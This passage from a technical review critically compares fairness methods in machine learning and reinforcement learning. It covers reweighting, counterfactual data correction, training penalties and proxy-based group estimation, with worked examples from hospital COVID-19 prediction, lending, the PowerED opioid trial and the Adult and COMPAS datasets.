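The agent with the group reward had the smallest spread on both measures. According to Yang, it found between 87.8% and 90.6% of cases, depending on the hospital group, while the plain network found between 86.3% and 92.0%. Switching from the plain network to reinforcement learning without the group reward raised the spread from 0.022 to 0.035, so about half of the improvement from adding the group reward only reversed that increase.

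Compared with XGBoost, the agent would have found about 13 more of the 1,056 cases but wrongly flagged about 1,300 more patients without the disease. Its false positive rate was also higher than the plain network's at every hospital group. In Bedfordshire it was 30.8%, compared with 19.2% for the plain network, which brought Bedfordshire closer to the other groups without benefiting its patients. A hospital might accept more false alarms if missed cases are much worse, but lowering the cut-off of an ordinary model would also reduce missed cases and increase false alarms.

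The result for true positives is also fragile. The published rates for Bedfordshire imply that its test data contained only 32 positive patients, and the agent found 29 of them. If it had found 30, the spread would have risen to about 0.023, roughly the same as the plain network's. The study gives confidence intervals for AUC and specificity but not for the spreads. The result for false positives is less fragile because far more patients tested negative.

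Weighted XGBoost is the most interesting alternative because ordinary reweighting reduced its true positive spread from 0.024 to 0.014 without lowering AUC, though its false positive spread did not change.

The weighted network would be an even closer comparison, but its figures are inconsistent. The main table lists a sensitivity (true positive rate) of 88.3% and a specificity of 68.6%, or a false positive rate of 31.4%. In the thesis, its true positive rates at the four hospital groups range from 75.0% to 87.5%, and its false positive rates from 12.1% to 20.0%. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rate in every group, so the two sets of figures must come from different cut-offs or different versions of the model.

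The test patients came from the same four hospital groups as the training patients. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* cautions that success on such data does not show that an improvement will hold at other institutions.

### Results by ethnicity

For the tests on ethnicity, Yang and colleagues trained the models on patients from Oxford and tested them on 38,964 patients, 1,963 of them with COVID-19, from the other three hospital groups. They left out patients whose recorded ethnicity was unknown, mixed or other. The next table shows the spreads across ethnic groups.

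| Test hospital | Measure | RL with group reward | Plain network | Adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | True positive spread | 0.047 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| | False positive spread | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| | AUC | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.865 |
| Birmingham | True positive spread | 0.057 | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| | False positive spread | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.039 |
| | AUC | 0.849 | 0.868 | 0.865 |
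| Bedfordshire | True positive spread | 0.030 | 0.059 | below 0.001 |
| | False positive spread | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| | AUC | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

The agent had a smaller spread than the plain network in five of the six comparisons, but a smaller spread than adversarial debiasing in only three. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Bedfordshire had roughly 140 positive patients, so some ethnic groups must have had very few, and a spread below 0.001 is hard to attribute to any method. The agent also cleared fewer healthy patients than the plain network at all three hospitals. In Portsmouth, its specificity was 51.2%, compared with 63.1% for the plain network.

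Reweighting XGBoost by ethnicity worsened the true positive spread in Portsmouth from 0.133 to 0.214, so the technique's success across hospitals doesn't mean it is reliable.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test by predicting the discharge status of intensive-care patients. Across ethnic groups, the spread in the agent's true positive rates was 0.032, the same as the weighted network's, and the spread in its false positive rates was 0.022, the same as unweighted XGBoost's. No other model did as well on both. But the agent had an AUC of 0.829 and a specificity of 53.9%, compared with 0.875 and 67.4% for XGBoost.

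### Deleting features or keeping them: the UK and Vietnam

The UK–Vietnam study is valuable because it compares the agent with feature removal on the same data. Yang and colleagues combined data from the four British hospital groups and the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City, and trained models on 19 features. Respiratory rate and temperature had the distributions that differed most between the Vietnamese hospital and the British ones.

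The differences may reflect the hospitals more than the patients. Busy staff in Vietnam may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and they measured temperature under the arm with non-digital thermometers. But respiratory rate was the most useful feature for predicting COVID-19, so removing it was likely to make predictions worse.

The test data covered 33,095 patients, of whom 364 were Vietnamese. The spreads in this table are across all five hospitals.

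| Model | True positive spread | False positive spread | AUC, all patients | AUC, Vietnamese patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.086 | 0.264 | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| Plain network | 0.075 | 0.246 | 0.866 | 0.723 |
| Network without respiratory rate | 0.052 | 0.196 | 0.839 | 0.694 |
| Network without temperature | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.863 | 0.768 |
| Network without either | 0.053 | 0.186 | 0.837 | 0.677 |
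| RL with group reward | 0.056 | 0.204 | 0.858 | 0.781 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.074 | 0.227 | 0.852 | 0.757 |

Removing both features reduced the false positive spread the most, from 0.246 to 0.186, but lowered the AUC from 0.866 to 0.837. The agent kept all the features and achieved most of that reduction, with a spread of 0.204 and an AUC of 0.858. Adversarial debiasing helped little and did slightly worse on all four measures than just removing temperature.

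The spreads also don't show which patients benefited. The plain network wrongly flagged 83% of the Vietnamese patients who did not have COVID-19. Removing both features lowered this to 78% but raised the false positive rate across all test patients, nearly all of them British, from 24% to 37%. So the gap closed mostly because the model got worse for British patients. With the agent, the Vietnamese rate fell to 76% and the overall rate rose only to 28%, which is a better reason to prefer the agent to deletion than the spreads are.

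The Vietnamese rates are based on only 364 patients and imply that 276 had COVID-19 and 88 did not. The plain network correctly cleared 15 of those 88, and the agent cleared 21. The agent also missed 16 cases, compared with 8 for the plain network. It therefore raised six fewer false alarms but missed eight more cases, which is not an obvious improvement for the hospital.

XGBoost, without any correction for bias, was best at ranking the Vietnamese patients by their likelihood of having COVID-19, with an AUC of 0.836. But the shared cut-off led it to flag 84% of the Vietnamese patients without the disease. One cut-off is unlikely to suit every hospital, because about three quarters of the Vietnamese hospital's patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in Britain, and many of the others had infections that look similar.

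A separate threshold for each hospital would be the natural remedy. Staff always know which hospital they are in, and a hospital is not a protected attribute, so the legal objection to separate thresholds for men and women does not apply. Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that an accurate model with separate thresholds would be hard to beat. Yang and colleagues recommend studying thresholds tailored to each site, but their comparison did not include them, a reweighted network or reweighted XGBoost. The study therefore shows that the agent can be better than deleting features, but not that it is better than the other simple methods.

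### Does reinforcement learning add anything to reweighting?

Yang and colleagues argue that supervised training adds up the errors in a batch, so the largest group dominates, whereas a reward lets the designer control when and how the network learns. I don't think this argument holds.

 The Q-network also learns from the average error over a batch, and patients from the largest group fill most of that batch too.

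The algebra points the same way. Suppose that among patients from group m with a certain set of test results, a share p have COVID-19. Ignoring later patients, the expected rewards are

answer "COVID-19": p × λₘ − (1 − p) × λ(negative)

answer "no COVID-19": (1 − p) × λₘ − p × λ(positive)

The first is larger when

p × (λₘ + λ(positive)) > (1 − p) × (λₘ + λ(negative))

A supervised classifier follows exactly the same rule if each training patient has a weight of λₘ + λₖ and the cut-off is 0.5. The reward is therefore equivalent to a set of training weights. The agent may still end up with a different classifier because its training is noisier, but it uses no additional information and optimizes the same objective.

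In the hospital experiments, the weighted versions of XGBoost and the network used weights for the group only, while the agent's reward also gave more weight to the rare label. Any advantage of the agent could therefore come from the choice of weights. The agent's best cut-off was 0.47, close to the default of 0.5, while those of the supervised models ranged from 0.02 to 0.31. Yang suggests that reinforcement learning may therefore need less adjustment at new hospitals, but the weights could also explain this difference, because giving the rare label more weight would raise a supervised model's scores too.

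Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, ran the missing comparison, using the same weights for reinforcement learning and supervised learning. They treated each record as a separate decision with no next state, which removes the artificial sequence. The reward was the weight for a correct answer and minus the weight for a wrong one, with

weight = 1 / (2 × share of the group among people with that label)

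The first dataset contains 393,423 short biographies, and the task is to predict which of 28 professions each person has. The dataset includes 17,236 female nurses and 1,735 male nurses, so a female nurse gets a weight of 0.55 and a male nurse 5.47. The average weight in every profession is 1. The second task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, with the writer's race estimated from dialect. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones are in standard American English.

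They tested three kinds of agent: DQN (deep Q-learning), PPO (a policy-gradient method) and LinUCB (a simpler linear method that favours answers whose value is still uncertain). In the table, the gap is the typical difference in true positive rates between the two groups, in percentage points (the root mean square over all labels). Training time is relative to ordinary supervised learning.

| Method | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Time | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Time |
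|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no weights | 81.0% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 72.3% | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| Supervised, weighted | 80.1% | 7.1 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 11.4 | 1.0 |
| DQN, weighted | 79.2% | 10.1 | 57.4 | 70.8% | 10.0 | 30.2 |
| PPO, weighted | 79.2% | 8.5 | 2.9 | 75.4% | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| LinUCB, weighted | 74.6% | 12.2 | 31.9 | 75.3% | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.8% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 75.6% | 11.6 | 5.7 |

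On the biographies, weighted supervised learning was more accurate than all three agents and had a smaller gap. DQN, the agent most similar to the hospital agent, took 57 times as long to train. On the tweets, weighted supervised learning beat PPO on both measures. DQN had a slightly smaller gap but was almost five points less accurate, and LinUCB was about as good as supervised learning.

The deep agents' gaps on the biographies also make the agents look fairer than they are, because both failed to recognise two very rare professions. A model that never identifies anyone as a rapper has a true positive rate of zero for both male and female rappers, which counts as perfectly fair.

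When Eshuijs and colleagues kept only eight professions with plenty of men and women, the difference between the two methods nearly vanished. Weighted supervised learning reached an accuracy of 86.3% with a gap of 2.4 points, and DQN reached 86.2% with a gap of 2.2. As expected from the algebra, the two methods have the same objective and produce similar results when there is enough data. However, DQN does worse than supervised learning on rare labels.

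A weaker baseline could have reversed the conclusion. An earlier team's weighted supervised learning, with theoretically equivalent weights, had reached only 75.7% accuracy and a gap of 13.9 points on the biographies. Both DQN and PPO would have beaten it easily.

The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between DQN and PPO. Eshuijs and colleagues also tried weighting each person in inverse proportion to the number of people with the same profession and gender. The data has 136 female rappers and 64,820 male professors, so each of those rappers would count about 477 times as much as each of the professors. With these weights, PPO's accuracy on the biographies fell from 79.2% to 45.8%.

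By contrast, giving the weighted models access to gender made little difference. Adding it as an input changed the gap by at most half a point. Removing traces of gender from the text data narrowed DQN's gap by 1.5 points but widened PPO's by 1.2. Most of these changes were within the noise.

Reinforcement learning could still be useful for a reward that cannot be written as a weight for each person, such as the measured gap between groups. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest such rewards for future work, but neither their study nor the hospital studies tested one.

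### Why group size is an unreliable guide

Weighting by size assumes that a small group has high error rates because it is small. The British hospital data show how this can go wrong. These are the true positive rates Yang reports for each hospital group. The two groups on the right supplied the least data.

| Model | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 86.3% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 90.6% |
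| RL without group reward | 87.1% | 91.1% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| RL with group reward | 87.8% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 90.6% |

Before any correction for group size, the models already detected a higher proportion of cases at Birmingham and Bedfordshire than at the other hospitals. Adding the group reward lowered the detection rates at both. The differences between hospitals shrank because the small hospitals lost their advantage, even though a bonus for small groups seems designed to raise their rates.

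The formula may explain this. The bonus is the same for correctly diagnosing a patient as for correctly clearing one, and most patients do not have COVID-19. With the rewards from the UK–Vietnam data, an agent given each patient's hospital would diagnose COVID-19 in Portsmouth when the probability exceeded 9%, but in Bedfordshire only when it exceeded 33%. The larger bonus for a small hospital therefore raises the probability needed to diagnose its patients. The effect would be weaker in practice because the real agent can only partly infer the hospital and the researchers adjusted the cut-off afterwards.

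In other cases, group weights do not change the agent's decisions. In the unbroken-employment example, good borrowers outnumber bad ones in both groups among people with five unbroken years, and bad borrowers outnumber good ones in both groups among people with gaps. An agent that cannot see the group will therefore approve everyone with unbroken employment and refuse everyone else, however heavily correct predictions about B are weighted, so the 30-point gap in true positive rates remains.

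A designer could instead give extra weight only to good borrowers in B. The agent's decisions don't change until that weight passes 2.6, and then it approves everyone, including all the people who will default. This equalises the error rates, but only because the agent no longer distinguishes good borrowers from bad. The problem is that employment history is less informative about B, and changing the weights cannot add the missing information.

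Eshuijs and colleagues saw both kinds of failure with LinUCB. On the tweets, a gap remained even when the groups were the same size for each label, which made every weight 1. On the biographies, the weights overcorrected. The unweighted model recognised female nurses more reliably than male ones, while the weighted model recognised male nurses more reliably.

*EQPO* (2025) applies a related form of group weighting to language models. Its proof that the weights improve fairness has the same limitation, because it assumes that all groups start with roughly equal accuracy. A designer who wants equal error rates would do better to measure them during training and raise the weight of the group with the highest error rate, as some of the supervised methods do.

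### Attempts to repeat the results

No independent team appears to have repeated the hospital experiments in 2025 or 2026. The UK–Vietnam study comes closest, but it shares its lead author, its method and most of its data with the original.

The nearest recent work, *Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to a different problem, training agents to sort complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings. For boilers, the agent reads seven features of a record and decides whether to inspect or defer. The reward includes a term for equal coverage of neighbourhoods, which Aldridge and colleagues report slows the process by 4% to 7%.

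That term divides the number of complaints the agent escalates by the number residents file, so it doesn't account for problems that go unreported. Earlier research on the city found that some neighbourhoods report the same problem three times as fast as others, and that richer and whiter neighbourhoods tend to report faster. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 faulty boilers, but residents report 90 in one and 30 in the other. An agent that escalates a third of the complaints from each would look perfectly fair by this measure, but it would send inspectors to 30 faulty boilers in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. Aldridge and colleagues recommend correcting the complaint counts for under-reporting before using them in the reward.

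## Sequences of decisions in which the attribute shapes later data

When a lender or clinic makes repeated decisions about the same people, a small difference between groups can grow. The protected attribute S affects a person's state, the state affects the decision, and the decision affects the next state. These effects remain when S is deleted from the inputs.

Suppose past discrimination has left credit scores averaging 620 in group A and 580 in group B. A lender that never sees S approves anyone who scores at least 600. A repaid loan adds 30 points to a borrower's score. Other companies charge everyone in B more, so they pay some bills late and each lose 5 points a year. Consider two applicants, one from each group, who are alike in everything that S does not affect. Each scores 10 points above their group's average.

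| | Applicant in A | Applicant in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 630 | 590 | 40 |
| First decision | Approve | Refuse | |
| Second score | 660 | 585 | 75 |
| Second decision | Approve | Refuse | |

The gap grows by 35 points, and 30 of those come from the lender's decision. Even if the yearly loss in B stopped immediately, the gap would still reach 70.

The decisions also determine what the lender can learn. It now knows that the applicant in A repays loans, but it has no such evidence about the applicant in B. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan et al., 2025) describes the same problem in hiring, where a company can evaluate only the people it hires. If the lender retrains its model on these records, its own earlier decisions will have made a history of repaid loans a new proxy for S.

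### Counterfactual fairness, once and over time

Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if its probability would have been the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(decision if S were s′) = P(decision if S were s)

Both probabilities are for the same person, given everything we have observed about that person. The comparison changes S and everything that S affects, but keeps the person's other background factors fixed. The applicant in B scored 10 points above the group average, so we estimate that the same person in A would have scored 630. The lender would then have approved the loan, so its refusal was unfair by this standard. Approving everyone who scores above their own group's average would be fair, but the lender would need to know S to do it.

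Counterfactual fairness applies to individuals, while demographic parity applies to groups. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* with a university where women tend to have lower exam scores because of barriers in their schooling. The university could achieve demographic parity by admitting only those women who had faced few barriers. Counterfactual fairness would instead require it to consider the score each woman would have had as a man.

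For a sequence, the probability of each action must be unaffected by S at every step t:

P(actionₜ if S were s′) = P(actionₜ if S were s)

Both sides now take the person's whole history as given and hold past actions fixed. At the second step, we therefore compare the applicant in B with a version of the same person in A whom the lender also refused. That version would score 630, not 660. The standard corrects for 45 points of the gap but not for the 30 points lost because of the first refusal.

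If the lender had used a fair policy from the start, both applicants would have received the same first decision and those 30 points would not have been lost. A stricter standard could also require a lender with an unfair past to correct for its earlier decisions. Adding a requirement can lower the best reward a policy can achieve but cannot raise it.

### Removing the attribute's influence before training

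A method introduced in January 2025 corrects the training data and leaves the learning algorithm alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PyCFRL*, present a code library that carries it out. The program starts from stored records of states, actions and rewards, then follows these steps:

1. It estimates the average first state in each group. It also fits a model, μ, that predicts the average next state and the average reward from the current state, the action and the group.
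2. For each person, it estimates the first state they would have had in the other group, by subtracting their own group's average and adding the other group's.
3. At each later step, it measures how far the person's actual state was from μ's prediction, and adds that difference to the prediction for the other group.
4. It adjusts the rewards in the same way, then averages each person's rewards across the groups, weighted by group size.
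5. It replaces each state with a list of the person's estimated states in every group, and trains an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the result.

The calculation in the third step is

estimated state in s′ = actual state − μ(previous state, action, s) + μ(estimated previous state in s′, action, s′)

Suppose the second score of the applicant in B is 588, which is 3 points higher than μ predicts after a refusal.

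| | In B | In A (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 590 | 590 − 580 + 620 = 630 |
| Predicted second score after refusal | 585 | 630 |
| Second score | 588 | 630 + 3 = 633 |

The policy receives the pair 633 and 588. If someone in A had scored 630, been refused and then scored 633, the program would have produced the same pair, so the policy has to treat the two people alike. Adding the original 40 points to the second score would give only 628, because it would ignore the effect that S had during the year. Because each estimate builds on the previous one, errors can accumulate.

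If a loan would earn $100 in group A and $80 in group B, and the groups are equally large, the adjusted reward is $90. Fairness does not require this adjustment, which Zhang and colleagues say is meant to increase the policy's total reward.

PyCFRL trains the policy with fitted Q-iteration, a version of Q-learning for stored data, so the lender doesn't have to experiment on real borrowers. But the lender must still know each applicant's group when it uses the policy, and must store the earlier estimates.

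If the estimated states were exact, every policy based on them would be counterfactually fair. The best such policy would also need only the current list of states, not the person's full history. With imperfect estimates, the theory gives upper bounds on the remaining unfairness and the lost reward. Both bounds shrink as the estimates and the fitted Q-values improve.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. S must stay fixed over time, and nothing outside the model may influence both S and the person's state. The rules that produce the next state must not change, and one person's outcomes must not affect another's. The bounds also require technical conditions, such as a Q-function that is linear in known features and data that cover those features well. The method also assumes additive noise, meaning that whatever made the applicant score 3 points above the prediction in B would also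 have added 3 points in A.

### Matching ranks instead of adding differences

Additive noise is unrealistic when one group's outcomes vary more than the other's. If scores in A are spread twice as widely as in B, someone 10 points above average in B corresponds to someone 20 points above average in A. The estimated first score should be 640, but the additive method gives 630.

The method that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026 matches ranks. It finds the applicant's percentile among people in the same group with the same previous state and action, then looks up the score at that percentile in the other group, using the estimated previous state there. If the applicant in group B is at the 70th percentile, the estimate is the score at the 70th percentile in group A.

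This requires a weaker assumption. For each feature, a single number must capture all the unobserved influences, and increasing that number must raise the feature in every group. Additive noise is a special case. The assumption fails if the same event helps one group and hurts the other. For example, a rise in house prices might do this if most people in A own their homes and most in B rent.

Finding percentiles takes more modelling than finding averages. The program usually needs separate models for each feature, often at 99 percentiles. In one simulation, using 9 percentiles instead of 99 raised the share of decisions that depended on the sensitive attribute S from 4.4% to 8.5%. The method also works only with a limited set of actions.

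### How the methods did in simulations

Both Zhang papers measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the person's group changed, so 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. PyCFRL's example has 500 simulated people, ten steps, one state variable and two actions. Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on 80% of the people and evaluated them on the rest.

| Policy | Total reward | Unfairness |
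|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Uses S | 8.606 | 0.407 |
| Ignores S | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Trained on corrected data | 7.358 | 0.042 |

Ignoring S did not make the policy fairer in this example. About 45% of its decisions would have changed if the person had belonged to a different group, slightly more than for the policy that used S, though the example gives no margins of error. Correcting the data removed most of the unfairness but lost about 12% of the improvement over random actions.

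In the newer paper, Zhang and colleagues simulated data that broke the additive assumption but satisfied their own. They varied the number of people from 100 to 2,000, with 20 steps each, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Rank matching was fairer than every other method except random actions, and its unfairness fell as the sample grew. The additive method was less fair, and its results varied widely. Two older corrections that adjust each step separately also left more unfairness, which supports carrying the estimates forward. But rank matching earned less reward than ignoring S.

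### The PowerED study

PowerED was a trial of a reinforcement-learning system meant to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time. Each week, the system chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a live call from a counsellor. Concern about its fairness came partly from earlier research, which found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A system that relies on reported pain could therefore give them fewer live calls even if ethnicity was not one of its inputs.

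Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on the trial's records, which covered 207 patients over 12 weeks. The state consisted of a patient's weekly pain score and a score for how much pain interfered with their life, and the reward was 7 minus their self-reported risk score for opioid medication. The table shows average unfairness over 50 repetitions.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
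|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses S | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Ignores S | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Additive correction | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Unlike in the PyCFRL simulation, ignoring S removed most of the unfairness, between 62% (for education) and 91% (for sex). Rank matching reduced it further for three of the attributes but did slightly worse than ignoring S for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with the pain scores, in which case estimation errors could outweigh any benefit from the correction.

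The estimates also vary between analyses. In an earlier analysis of these patients by several of the same researchers, unfairness by ethnicity was 0.16 with the additive correction and 0.21 when S was ignored. The correction had no such advantage in the newer analysis.

These data make it hard to tell how much fairness reduced performance. Average total rewards ranged only from 56.92 to 57.49 across all the policies, including random actions, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.8. Because choosing calls at random did almost as well as using a trained policy, a fairer policy had little reward to lose.

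A more basic problem is that Zhang and colleagues calculated the unfairness scores from rank matching's own estimates, because nobody can observe what a patient would have reported as a member of another group. This could favour rank matching, since the policy and the test may share errors.

They also fitted a simulator to the PowerED data and generated 1,000 artificial patients, which made a better test because the patients' true counterfactual states were known. Rank matching was again fairer than ignoring S for education (0.109 compared with 0.168), age (0.113 and 0.155) and sex (0.099 and 0.118). Its total reward was lower by about 3% to 14% of the gain over random actions, depending on the attribute. But for ethnicity, the case that motivated the work, ignoring S was slightly fairer than rank matching (0.083 compared with 0.091), and one of the older step-by-step corrections was fairer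 than both (0.053).

The case for rank matching, the more complicated method, was even weaker in a second dataset, which covered 1,565 American medical interns over 26 weeks. Each week, the policy decided whether to send an intern a phone notification meant to improve well-being. With sex as S, unfairness was 0.14 for a policy that used S, 0.07 for one that ignored it, 0.05 for the additive correction and 0.06 for rank matching. In a simulator fitted to these data, unfairness was 0.096 when the policy ignored S, 0.015 with the additive correction and 0.039 with rank matching.

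The harm from excluding S therefore depends heavily on how strongly S affects the state. A clinic would do well to estimate that effect before applying a correction, because if the effect is weak and the clinic has only a few hundred patients, the correction may add more error than it removes.

### Penalising gaps during training

A designer can instead leave the data alone and penalise differences between groups while the agent learns. This needs no estimate of anyone's counterfactual state. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, added such a penalty to PPO, the policy-gradient method. They put it in the training objective and not in the reward itself:

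penalty = α × gap in past rewards + β × gap in expected future rewards

The second term is useful in a sequence because it can discourage a decision before the resulting gap appears.

The method was tested in a simulated game where agents plant, ripen and eat berries. Half the agents can move only every second turn, and this slowness is the sensitive attribute. Training ran for 1,000 games of 3,000 steps, followed by 1,000 test games. The best settings reduced the gap in rewards between fast and slow agents by 50% to 60%.

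In the fairest version by this measure, fast agents' rewards fell by 56% and slow agents' by 53%. La Malfa and colleagues present the similar losses as a shared sacrifice, but the penalty was supposed to help the slow agents. Much of the reduction in the gap may also have come from everyone earning less. If fast agents had earned 100 and slow agents 60, these losses would leave them with about 44 and 28, shrinking the gap from 40 to 16. Cutting everyone's rewards by 55% would already shrink it to 18.

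The penalty worked less well for counterfactual fairness. La Malfa and colleagues compared games in which no agent was slow with games in which all were, and only high values of α and β improved on ordinary PPO. The fairest setting reduced the two groups' rewards by 38% and 42%. The game also resembles lending only loosely, because the agents with the sensitive attribute make their own decisions, while borrowers are subject to a lender's decisions.

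In FAReL, Cimpean and colleagues treat performance and each fairness measure as separate rewards, then train a network to find many policies, each with a different trade-off. Stakeholders can compare these policies before choosing one, so no one has to fix the weight of the penalty in advance. For demographic parity, the reward is the negative of the gap between groups, calculated over a window of recent decisions. The length of the window matters because a policy can balance 1,000 decisions overall while treating one group badly in the latest 100.

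FAReL was tested on simulated hiring, where an agent builds a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population, and on simulated checks for credit-card fraud. In hiring, it found policies with small gaps between men and women and little loss of performance. However, this was an easy test, because an agent trained only for performance already had small gaps. In a harder test, men received a bonus of 0.1 in the performance reward, and the gaps stayed small when the agent also optimised for fairness. Fraud detection involved sharper trade-offs, especially for equal opportunity.

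FAReL's simulators show whether each decision was correct. A real employer can evaluate only the people it hires, so it would have to estimate the equal opportunity gap, though it could still calculate the demographic parity gap.

### How much depends on the causal model

Correcting the data requires a claim about why the groups differ. The preprocessing methods treat the whole 40-point difference in first scores as an effect of S. But suppose 35 of those points arose because the lender happens to recruit its customers in B through branches in areas where everyone has weaker credit. The applicant who scored 590 would then have scored 595 as a member of A, and the lender would still have refused the loan. Its decision would have been counterfactually fair, yet its records could look the same as if S had caused all 40 points. As Kilbertus and colleagues proved for single decisions, data alone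 cannot always settle such questions.

Even a correct causal model doesn't determine which effects of S to remove. If Hispanic patients feel the same pain as others but report less of it, adjusting their scores upward gives them the care they need. If they have less pain, the same adjustment sends counsellors to people who may not need them. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form requires the adjustment in both cases, because ethnicity affects the reported score in both. A clinic that considers actual pain a legitimate reason for a difference would need a version of the standard that allows ethnicity to affect the score through actual pain.

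Defenders can reply that every fairness criterion depends on an assumption like this. Equal opportunity assumes that the labels are correct. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, so it needs a measure of similarity. Cimpean and colleagues found that changing this measure could substantially change how fair a fraud-detection policy appeared. Demographic parity needs neither labels nor a causal model, but using it as a goal assumes that no difference between the groups justifies different approval rates.

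A critic can't reject counterfactual fairness merely for making assumptions, but its assumptions are harder to check than those behind some other fairness measures. Two auditors who disagree about whether approval rates ought to be equal can still agree on what the rates are. A lender can test some of its labels by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. With counterfactual fairness, auditors who draw different causal graphs may disagree about how unfair the policy is, and no experiment can show how the same person's life would have gone in a different group.

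An auditor can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation under several plausible graphs and publishing the ordinary approval rates alongside the results. Outside evidence also helps. In PowerED, for example, a measure of pain that did not rely on patients' reports could help show whether the groups differed in pain or in how they described it.

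## Correction when group labels are missing or restricted by law

Nearly every correction described so far needs S for at least the people in the training data. Lenders often don't have it because the law stops them from asking, and the field is often blank in hospital records. A designer can then estimate S, penalise the features that correlate with it, or protect whichever people the model serves worst without using named groups.

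### Estimating the group from a name and an address

The usual American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census figures on the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. For each group, it calculates

P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and 70% to A, and that an area is home to 0.3% of all members of B but only 0.1% of all members of A. The two products are 0.30 × 0.003 and 0.70 × 0.001, so a person with that surname in that area has a 56% chance of belonging to B.

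The formula assumes that surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each group. It also works badly for people who took a spouse's surname or live in mixed areas.

Even random errors in estimated group labels distort an audit. The lender that approved 70% of A and 40% of B had 1,000 people in each group. If the estimates put a random 20% of each group in the wrong one, the people labelled A are 800 from A and 200 from B, and their approval rate is 64%. The rate for those labelled B is 46%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30.

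Errors that are not random can make the measured gap too large. Suppose the estimates label everyone in A correctly but mislabel 200 members of B who live in mostly-A areas, and the lender approved 160 of those 200. The measured approval rates are then about 72% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 42 points. An auditor can correct for random errors by finding out how common they are, for example from a sample of people who report their own group. In the random-error example, the errors shrink the gap to 0.6 of its true size, so dividing the measured 18 points by 0.6 recovers the true 30. Errors that are not random can't be corrected this simply.

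Estimated labels also weaken a correction. If the lender reweights its past decisions until the estimated groups have equal approval rates, the random errors above still leave the true groups with weighted approval rates of about 65% and 45%. Two thirds of the bias remains in the training data, and an audit using the same estimates would find none.

### Penalising features related to the attribute

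A designer who has no values of S may still know which features go with it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, keep those features as inputs but discourage the model from making predictions that follow them. Their method, FairRF, minimises

prediction error + η × sum over related features of [λⱼ × |covariance of feature j with the predictions|] + β × sum of λⱼ²

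Here η sets the strength of the whole penalty. The weights λⱼ add up to 1, and the program adjusts them during training. The last term stops the program from putting all the weight on one feature.

The justification is a theorem about correlations. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with S, and the predictions have none with the feature, then the correlation between the predictions and S can be at most

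√(1 − ρ²)

This is a weak guarantee unless the feature almost duplicates S. The loyalty card has a correlation of 0.6 with the group, so predictions unrelated to the card could still have a correlation of up to 0.8 with the group. Even at ρ = 0.9, the limit is 0.44.

The program also sets the weights in a strange way. Because it minimises the total penalty, it gives the most weight to the features whose covariance with the predictions is smallest. With β = 0.5 and two features whose covariances are 0.1 and 0.3, it chooses weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the feature with the larger covariance gets less weight. This does fit Zhao and colleagues' aim of fairness without much loss of accuracy, because it favours the changes that reduce accuracy least.

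They tested FairRF with gender as S in Adult and race as S in the COMPAS reoffending data. The related features were age, relationship and marital status in Adult, and sex and two versions of an existing risk score in COMPAS. The gaps below are differences in average scores, not in yes-or-no decisions, and are given in percentage points over five runs.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
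|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6% | 4.6 | 8.9 | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Related features deleted | 80.1% | 12.4 | 7.1 | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| FairRF | 83.2% | 2.5 | 6.6 | 66.1% | 16.6 | 14.3 |
| Same penalty on S itself | 84.5% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |

Deleting the related features nearly tripled the equal opportunity gap on the Adult dataset, and FairRF did clearly better. On COMPAS, FairRF achieved most of the benefit of having the sensitive feature S.

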